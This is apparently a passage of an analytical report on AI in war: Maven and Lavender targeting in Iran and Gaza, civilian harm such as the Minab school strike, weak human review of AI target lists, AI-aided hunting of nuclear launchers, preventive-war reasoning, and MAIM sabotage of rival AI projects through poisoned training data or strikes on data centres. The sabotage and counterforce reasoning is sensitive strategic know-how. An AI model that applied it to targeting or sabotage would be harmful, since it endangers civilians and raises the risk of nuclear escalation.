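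A shortage of targets used to limit Israeli bombing. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), an analysis by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, cites the Israeli magazine +972, which found that the air force had previously run out of targets of military value at 100 to 200 strikes a day. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Israel announced 11,000 targets, or about 478 a day.

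A second system, Lavender, scored people by how closely they resembled known militants. In April 2024 six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that a check had found it wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

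The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The six officers' matching accounts are substantial evidence, but outsiders have not been able to check them against the system's records.

### Iran: one system from detection to strike

The Maven Smart System, which the United States used in the Iran war, covers more of the process. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven, built mainly by the software company Palantir, gathers drone video, satellite images, radar signals and documents. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, taking into account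 time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program.

Maven also includes a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude during the opening campaign. Staff can question it in ordinary English and use it to look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Other press reports, summarised by The Decoder, describe a larger role for the whole system, including ranking targets, recommending weapons and assessing the legal grounds for a strike.

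Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says it is unclear how closely people examined each target.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to White House figures cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven's contribution is harder to establish. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance when Al-Monitor (2026) asked. In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had made the strikes possible and cut targeting "from days into seconds". Stanley also testified that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours, which is a different measure and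 a smaller reduction. Stanley was also arguing for extending these tools across the whole department.

### How much of the tempo is due to AI

The table compares recent air campaigns. Airwars collected the figures for all but the last row. Armed forces count targets differently, so only the large differences mean much.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
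| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | About 3,000 | 6 months | 16 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | 23 days | 478 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | About 1,000 | 52 days | 19 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | 13,000 | 38 days | 342 |

The rows for 2025 are the most informative. The American command responsible for the Middle East was already using Maven in 2024, when its version drew on 179 sources of data, but it struck only about 19 targets a day in Yemen in 2025. Israel had used the Gospel in Gaza well before it attacked Iran in June 2025, yet it struck targets in Iran at less than a sixth of its Gaza rate. The rate of strikes clearly depends heavily on the size of the enemy, the number of aircraft committed and the purpose of the campaign.

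CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. But another CSIS study, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, explains that American forces were working from a target list drawn up long before the war. After day 10 the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and new targets took time to find and check.

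Faster software has diminishing returns. Suppose it takes 20 hours to find and check a target and 4 hours to prepare an aircraft and fly there. If software cuts the first stage to 1 hour, the total falls from 24 hours to 5. Cutting that stage to a few seconds saves only one more hour, because the aircraft still needs 4 hours.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. Software can find more objects that resemble known targets, but those objects may not be worth hitting.

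AI's effect on the number of people needed for targeting is clearer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, but that can't explain all of such a large gap. AI also sped up warnings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an American air force officer, cites a general who said that threat reports now reach cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

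### Massing, cost and the commander's role

The front in Ukraine shows that ground forces that gather in the open are now in great danger, but scattered launchers can still concentrate their fire. Russia has often launched 700 drones and missiles in a day. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the 2026 war. Its launches then fell sharply, and the Israeli military reported that 70 percent of Iran's missile launchers were out of action by day 16. Faster targeting had reduced Iran's fire, but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

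The cost of a strike has fallen mostly for reasons other than AI. In Iran, American forces began with long-range missiles costing about $3.5 million each. After destroying enough of Iran's air defences to fly close to their targets, they were able to switch to guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. The campaign as a whole remained expensive. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* estimated the cost of the first 100 hours, and now gives a revised figure of $16.5 billion by day 12. American forces had struck about 5,500 targets by then, at an average of about $3 million per target.

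Onboard guidance makes small drones cheaper to use. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target one time in five under jamming, so each hit costs $2,500. If a $100 guidance unit raises the hit rate to one in two, each hit costs $1,200. These numbers are invented, but the saving is plausible. It is small compared with the saving from using a drone instead of a $3.5 million missile.

The commander's role has changed more directly. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his staff once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Commanders can now start with a ranked list of options. The software also has some influence over their decisions, because it selects what they see. An officer who chooses among three proposed strikes may never see a fourth option, such as waiting. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and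 a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that control over this selection increasingly matters more than better sensors or faster weapons. The essay is an opinion piece with no cases, but its point follows from how Maven works.

AI has also created new targets. Early in the war, Iran struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which Stanley saw as an attempt to hit the computing power behind American AI.

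### Why sceptics see a familiar kind of war

Much of the fighting in Ukraine would be familiar to a soldier of 1916. Minefields and artillery stopped Ukraine's main offensive in 2023, and infantry still have to take and hold trenches, often for gains of a few hundred metres. An essay from the Hoover Institution uses the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy to put this in historical context. Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812, while Hitler's tanks managed about 10 in 1941. Dupuy thought that enemies usually counter a new technology faster and more cheaply than its inventors developed it. The essay also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that tactics and doctrine affect the outcome of battles more than better equipment does.

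The jamming and camouflage that defeat drones in Ukraine support Dupuy's point. The sceptics' weakest claim is that the way soldiers die has changed little. By most estimates, drones now cause more casualties in Ukraine than artillery does, and they have made it dangerous to move supplies even many kilometres behind the front. But people fly most of those drones, so this is better evidence that cheap aircraft have changed war than that AI has.

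Iran offers a different reason for scepticism. The campaign there changed how quickly an air force can destroy a list of targets, but it did not make a government more likely to give in once they are destroyed. Cooper said American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, but nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran had a new supreme leader from the same family, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

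### What the major powers plan next

American policy nevertheless assumes that speed will decide future wars. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It requires the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any internal rule that slows adoption, unless the law requires that rule. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

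Seven projects are meant to lead the department's adoption of AI. Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI, including swarms of drones. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. Two of the others put AI models and agents into the department's everyday work.

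The remaining project, Project Grant, bears most directly on strategic stability. It is supposed to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure". The strategy doesn't explain what this means in practice. If it means frequently changing what American forces do near a rival, the rival would have fewer regular patterns to help it judge what is normal.

Chinese writers call the coming form of war "intelligentised". *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian military writing from 2014 to 2024 in the original languages. In the official Chinese account, war has passed through the ages of blades, firearms and machines into an age of information networks, in which the aim is to paralyse an opponent by striking the command posts, radars and data links that hold its forces together. In the next age, according to this account,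 AI will analyse the battlefield and propose plans, machines will do more of the fighting, and each side will try to disrupt the thinking of the other's leaders.

Chinese forecasts are more cautious than the slogan. Two scholars, Hu and Sun, expect AI to handle mainly routine tasks such as intelligence analysis until about 2030. They expect small autonomous swarms around 2050 and AI command of whole formations at some undefined point in the distant future.

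Russian authors write more about better command systems, robots and cheap ways to offset Western strength than about a new age of war. Some claim that AI could make weapons 5 to 15 times as effective, but they expect autonomous combat robots to be 10 to 15 years away. They worry that AI could enable a first strike that destroys a country's leadership or nuclear forces.

Military journals show what officers discuss but can't establish what their forces can do. The war in Ukraine has also pulled Russian attention back to large conventional battles. The literature does show, however, that the competition is self-reinforcing. Chinese authors describe the United States as the leader in intelligentised war, while the American strategy gives the need to stay ahead of adversaries as the reason for moving quickly. Russian authors acknowledge the danger of an arms race but consider falling behind worse.

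### Whether limits on civilian harm have moved

The clearest case of a looser limit on civilian deaths comes from Gaza, where commanders, not software, loosened it. The officers who spoke to +972 said that in the early weeks commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month. The software supplied so many more targets that officers could apply the looser limit far more often.

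On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main intelligence database, according to Pentagon investigators' findings that reached the American press in September and were summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Some headquarters staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

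The investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the opposing view in its title. The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest, because people made the original mistake years before the war and some of their successors trusted software to catch it. Errors like this long predate AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

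Evidence from a longer period is suggestive but weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia after Maven's image-recognition models arrived there in December 2017. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no evidence that the models had reduced it. But the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, and the military has not revealed which strikes used Maven.

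American institutions for preventing civilian deaths have weakened for reasons unrelated to technology. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had sharply cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such deaths. In July, more than four months after the Minab strike, commanders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind it, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The White House still insisted that every target in Iran was a legitimate military one, which it would have had no need to do if it had abandoned the norm against attacking civilians.

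### Whether people still approve strikes

The norm that a person approves each strike has also been stronger in public statements than in practice. Ukrainian manufacturers and American commanders both endorse it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about this norm, because the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the American strategy requires contracts to permit "any lawful use". Even earlier, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, had told a government symposium he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

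The value of human approval depends on how many of the software's mistakes it catches. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times. At those rates, out of 1,000 objects, the software alone would get about 400 wrong and analysts alone would get 160 wrong. Even if reviewers rejected none of the software's correct answers, they would have to catch more than 60 percent of its mistakes to end up with fewer errors than analysts working alone.

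Newer models are probably more accurate, so reviewers would need to correct a smaller share of their output. But a reviewer who has 20 seconds to decide, or who assumes that the software has already checked the data, may catch very few mistakes. Any strike that this reviewer approves would still satisfy a rule that requires only a person's approval.

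## Reasons to strike first: exposed arsenals and fast shifts in power

American and Israeli aircraft spent more than five weeks in early 2026 hunting Iran's missile launchers, many of them trucks that hide in tunnels and come out to fire. Russia, China and North Korea carry nuclear missiles on similar trucks. If AI made such launchers easy to find, a government in a crisis might see a reason to attack pre-emptively, destroying a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. A state could also have a motive for preventive attack if its leaders expected a rival's progress in AI to leave their country much weaker later.

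### How software could find hidden missiles

States protect their nuclear forces by putting them in hardened silos, hiding and moving them, and building many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that an attacker can now defeat all three kinds of protection more easily. According to their Belfer Center summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If two warheads aimed at the same silo succeed or fail independently, their chance of destroying it would have been 17 percent in 1985 and 99 percent in 2017.

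Silos have become more vulnerable mainly because missile guidance improved, without machine learning. This matters for AI because a state that no longer trusts its silos has to rely more on hiding its weapons.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Attackers now have radar satellites that see through cloud, drones that can circle for hours, ground sensors, and receivers that pick up radio signals. But a satellite soon passes out of view, a drone watches only a small area, and a radio signal may give only a rough location. Software could fill these gaps by combining the data. When a satellite spots a large vehicle near a missile base, a program could check whether any radio signals came from the same place, work out which roads the vehicle could have taken, and send a drone to look there.

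A hypothetical example shows why combining data from different sensors helps. Suppose a country has 50 launchers among 10,000 large trucks. Radar software flags 90 percent of the launchers but also 2 percent of the ordinary trucks, which makes 45 launchers and 199 false alarms. A second program, which analyses radio signals, flags 80 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the ordinary trucks. If the two programs' errors are independent, both will flag only 36 launchers and about 2 ordinary trucks. The attacker would have few false targets but would miss 14 launchers. That would be an excellent result in a conventional war, but it would not be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

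Missile submarines hide by being quiet in a very large ocean. Sensors could listen for them at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and software could pick out their faint sound from the noise of ships, whales and weather. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes Task Force Ocean, an American naval research project that tried to train software to outperform people at tracking. Payne imagined swarms of underwater robots that would detect a submarine from tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. Hiding has failed before. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during some periods of the Cold War.

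### What it takes to destroy every launcher

If an attacker has the same chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each outcome is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 50 is that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% |
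| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Even a 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher is hard to achieve. An attacker must find the launcher, track it, get a working weapon there in time and destroy it. If each step succeeds 97 percent of the time, all four succeed only about 89 percent of the time.

Missile defences would help the attacker. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker can shoot down half of them, the chance of escaping all retaliation in the 95 percent case rises from 8 percent to about 28 percent.

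The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose one AI system does all the tracking, and it either works perfectly, with probability 0.95, or fails completely. Each launcher still faces a 95 percent chance of destruction, but the chance that none survives rises from 8 percent to 95 percent. In the remaining 5 percent of cases, all 50 survive and can fire back. Real systems would fall between these extremes. An attacker that relied on one system for all its tracking might have much better odds than those in the table, but it could not confirm this without starting a nuclear war.

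Whether a leader would strike first also depends on what odds of success the leader would accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. On that view, a leader with a 60 percent chance of complete success would think mainly about the 40 percent chance of falling short.

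The war in Iran was a real, if imperfect, test of launcher hunting. In March, Israel variously claimed that about 60 to 70 percent of Iran's launchers had been destroyed or disabled. *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact* gives the lower figure as a share of an estimated 470. Kogan (2026), in *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*, reports that at the start of April American intelligence thought about half had survived, including launchers that bombing had buried but not destroyed. By May, the American estimate for surviving mobile launchers had risen to about 70 percent, according to a New York Times report cited in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, disputes that picture, estimating that Iran lost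 about half its launchers and noting that the country's rate of fire fell (FDD, 2026).

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. A launcher trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance may be usable again within a month. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that by May Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites and launchers. A nuclear power that recovered its launchers this way could still retaliate, even a month after the attack.

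All these estimates are far below 99 percent, although the attackers controlled much of the sky and had weeks to search. A nuclear attacker would have some advantages, since its warheads destroy trucks over a much wider area and it could strike by surprise, before the launchers left their bases. But it would need to hit nearly every launcher within an hour or so, because any it missed could fire.

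### Why hiding still works

Launchers also move while the attacker's weapon is on its way. Horowitz argues that locating a launcher is therefore only the first step, because the attacker must then pass the location to a weapon, launch it and wait for it to arrive. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs more than 50 warheads to cover that area, because the circles of destruction have to overlap. If the weapon takes 10 minutes, eight warheads are enough. Roads and terrain would reduce both numbers, but the area grows with the square of the delay, so fast weapons based nearby may threaten mobile launchers more than better software does. An attacker could also update the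 weapon's course in flight if it could keep the launcher in view the whole time.

The obstacles to tracking submarines at sea are mostly physical. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone that detects a submarine has trouble reporting it. The drone must also stay quiet, and a small vehicle carries little power. A line of sensors across a narrow passage can detect a passing submarine, but a submarine that continues at 10 kilometres an hour could be up to 240 kilometres away a day later. Horowitz expects that tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that the attacker would first need advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

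Defenders can use AI too, above all to deceive. Suppose the country with 50 launchers adds 150 decoy trucks that look like launchers on radar and emit the same radio signals. The attacker's two programs will flag 108 of the decoys along with the 36 launchers, so the attacker's list grows from 38 vehicles to 146. Combining data removed ordinary trucks because they rarely resemble launchers in two ways at once, but it can't remove good decoys, which resemble launchers in every way the attacker can measure.

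Edward Geist makes this argument at length in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book on AI and nuclear war. The political scientist James Fearon summarises it in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Geist thinks that results in theoretical computer science make it certain that no computer could combine sensor data well enough for a completely successful first strike. That is probably too strong, because such results usually show that a perfect solution would take impossibly long in the hardest cases, and an attacker might settle for a good approximation. But a good approximation would probably miss a few launchers, which is enough to ruin a disarming strike.

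Fearon argues more modestly that even a very capable AI system could not give leaders a trustworthy estimate of a first strike's chances, because the strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt and nobody can rehearse it. A threatened state would also have other ways to retaliate, such as hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggling them into the attacker's territory. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia in Lake Baikal, if the oceans became transparent.

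These remedies take time, and some are frightening. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The three work at or with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and worry that AI could speed up research so much that attackers would find new methods faster than defenders could rebuild their forces. They favour preparing many different means of attack instead of perfecting a few, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Their concern applies most to submarines and warheads, since a state can build decoy trucks in months.

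Poor states are more exposed than rich ones. Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep their arsenals safe while countries with small arsenals struggle. They also argue that a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons can make a first strike easier, because the attacker has fewer targets to destroy while its sensors and conventional missiles keep improving. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all of them is about 60 percent for ten launchers and 8 percent for 50.

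Fearon doubts that any leader would calmly plan a first strike because AI had improved the odds. He thinks the greater danger is mutual fear in a crisis, when each side worries that the other may be about to strike. Even imperfect tracking adds to that fear if it reduces the damage an attacker would suffer after striking first. In the earlier example, that reduction meant striking first made sense at a lower probability of enemy attack. A government with a small arsenal may also respond by automating its forces.

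### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

Preventive war is puzzling because some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting, as in the earlier example of the disputed territory. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why a rising state and a declining state may still fail to reach a settlement.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 per period from then on, after subtracting the costs of war. If it waits until its rival has grown stronger, it can expect only 0.2 per period from fighting. It values each period at nine tenths of the one before (a discount factor of 0.9), so fighting now is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 5.0.

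The rising state wants to avoid this war. The most it can offer in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it will concede only 0.2 each period, because that is all the declining state could then win by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 2.8, to the declining state, which does better to fight. The rising state might sincerely promise more, but no court could hold it to the promise once it was strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

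A smaller shift need not cause war. If fighting later were worth 0.45 a period, peace could be worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 5.05, slightly more than war.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. The full fall from 0.5 to 0.2 can pass peacefully if it is spread over five periods (through 0.45, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.26, for instance), because the rising state can offer enough at each stage to make waiting worthwhile. This helps explain why people who expect AI to improve very suddenly also worry about preventive war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI systems that do their own research might compress a decade of AI development into a year. A state that led in such research could pass through all five stages before its rival had time to bargain.

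Fearon himself doubts that AI could make a nuclear power so weak. He points to North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's and about 2 percent of China's. But its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and it has kept them despite decades of American superiority. If a state can still destroy some of its rival's cities, the rival's better drones or larger economy will not put its survival at risk. In the example's terms, a secure arsenal keeps the later value of fighting from falling very far, at least in disputes over survival. The preventive motive therefore depends heavily on whether AI could expose nuclear forces. If it can't, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would lose money, influence and perhaps disputed territory, which are much weaker reasons to start a war.

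### When nobody knows whose AI is better

In the example, both states know how power is shifting. Payne thinks that AI will make such shifts unusually hard to judge. He expects a slightly better military AI to defeat a slightly worse one decisively, other things being equal, whereas even North Korea's crude nuclear arsenal can deter a far more advanced opponent. But he thinks nobody would know before a war whose AI was better. The wars of the 2020s give only limited support to his claim that a small advantage in AI would be decisive, because aircraft, ammunition and politics have mattered so much. His claim about uncertainty is stronger, because inspectors can count missiles, but the value of a military AI system depends on software they cannot see and on how well it works against an enemy it has not yet faced.

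*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that existing tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win, which would leave no settlement that both would accept, as in the earlier example of war by algebra. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Fearon sees a possible benefit in such doubts, because if both sides suspect that their own systems are compromised, both may hesitate to start any complicated operation.

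Uncertainty can also create a preventive motive if leaders expect their share of power to fall on average. Suppose they think the balance will probably stay at 0.5 but might collapse to 0.2. Peace can be worth up to 5.5 if the balance stays and up to 2.8 if it collapses. War is worth 5.0, so it becomes the better choice once they put the chance of collapse above about 19 percent. If they instead think their share is as likely to rise to 0.8 as to fall to 0.2, the average is still 0.5 and they have no reason to attack. Two governments can both expect to lose ground if each believes that the other is secretly ahead.

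Rendall and colleagues nonetheless give several reasons to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. An attack might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove missiles from Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. AI could also add to an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so in a crisis there both Beijing and Washington would have one more reason to think that controlling it was urgent.

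### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn the preventive motive into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would disable any project that came close to superintelligence, because they would fear both domination by its owner and an AI that nobody could control. A government that expects this has little reason to race. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

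They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project, and could then secretly sabotage it, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then destroy the building with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think the standoff largely exists already, because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers might still get in.

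MAIM addresses the commitment problem by letting the declining state stop its rival from acquiring the technology that would make the rival's promises worthless. The declining state therefore no longer has to trust those promises. To keep sabotage from growing into war, its proponents want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, place large data centres far from cities, and let AI inspectors check a facility and report only whether it is breaking the rules.

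Their historical examples are less encouraging than they suggest. By their account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment around 2010, is a better precedent for covert sabotage, but it did not end Iran's programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

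Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The claims are that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, that China will then delay the American project by at least six months, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, which makes about 25 percent for all three. The figures are personal judgements, and raising each to 80 percent would roughly double the result, to 51 percent. But MAIM still needs several uncertain things to happen together, which makes it hard to call the default.

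Delaney's strongest objection is that progress towards superintelligence has no obvious line that would trigger an attack, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event nobody could miss. A country could keep adding computing power in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Schelling's work suggests that rivals would have trouble agreeing on any limit of this kind. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter, since Russia has reason to be cautious about flying into NATO airspace even though it doesn't know exactly which flight would be shot down.

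A state would also need to know what its rival was doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the arrangement can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough ability to sabotage them. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks outsiders can estimate a country's computing power but are unlikely to learn from external signs alone whether it is running a military project or a shopping service. An attacker relying on such signs could destroy the wrong data centre.

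Stronger defences could increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A rival that could once have slowed a project quietly would have to choose between accepting it and bombing a nuclear power. Weak defences are dangerous too. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, notes that an attack that takes few resources may be worth trying even when it has little chance of success. The attacker may also expect to escape punishment if the victim cannot prove who was responsible. Mueller adds that the country that is behind might accept retaliation against its own AI industry, because it would be giving up a weaker industry to damage a stronger one.

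These points weaken the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, an attacker gains almost nothing by going first, because the victim can still retaliate. Successful sabotage, by contrast, slows the rival down. The victim would still have its nuclear weapons, which should discourage missile strikes on data centres but may do little to prevent an attacker from corrupting a training run. If the sabotaged AI was also helping to defend its owner's networks, the attack would make the next one easier, giving each side a reason to move first. Covert sabotage between the major AI powers is therefore fairly likely, but it may slow their projects without deterring anyone from racing.

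### How long a lead in AI lasts

Both preventive war and MAIM become much less likely if nobody can stay far ahead in AI. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI models anyone can download were not far behind the leading companies' own.

A three-month lead in software is short compared with the years that armed forces usually need to absorb a new technology. The leading state would still have to build weapons, train people and change its plans, and its rival could have similar software long before the leader finished. Fearon expects the greatest military advantage to go to the country that best uses AI to improve its arms industry, and success at that depends on government and society as much as on AI.

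Chinese leaders may also be content to come second. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies do the expensive early research, then copy the results and try to apply them better. An attack on American data centres would then destroy research that China hoped to use. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, the Chinese scholar Cai argues more generally that leading powers lose their technological advantages as other countries learn from them. The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, but most countries have never built one.

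Comparisons between released models may understate American leads, because a company may have a stronger model that it has not released. China also has fewer advanced chips, so it might be unable to run an equally good model on the same scale. A lead of a few months also matters more when progress speeds up. If AI took over AI research and made it ten times as fast, a company that started three months before its rival would make about as much progress in those months as it would have made in two and a half years at the old pace.

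A rival's ability to catch up also depends partly on access to the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that spying could make any advantage short-lived, which would weaken the case for preventive attack. Better security at AI companies would keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but it could also prolong the leader's advantage and leave rivals less sure of what the leader was building. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race should not want AI companies to have the highest level of security, because rivals who can see into a project and quietly disrupt it have less reason to bomb it.

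## Speed, false alarms and trust in machines

A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack can plan to launch on warning rather than strike first. This means firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The government can also authorise lower-ranking commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both plans make retaliation more certain, but launch on warning could turn a sensor error into a nuclear war, and delegating authority gives more people the power to start one. AI could push governments towards these plans by making war faster, or it could make the plans safer by distinguishing real attacks from false alarms.

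### Less time to decide, or more

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose sensors and staff need 8 minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and launch crews need 7 minutes to carry out an order. A leader who wants to fire before the warheads land then has 15 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and arrives in 15 minutes, the leader has no time to decide.

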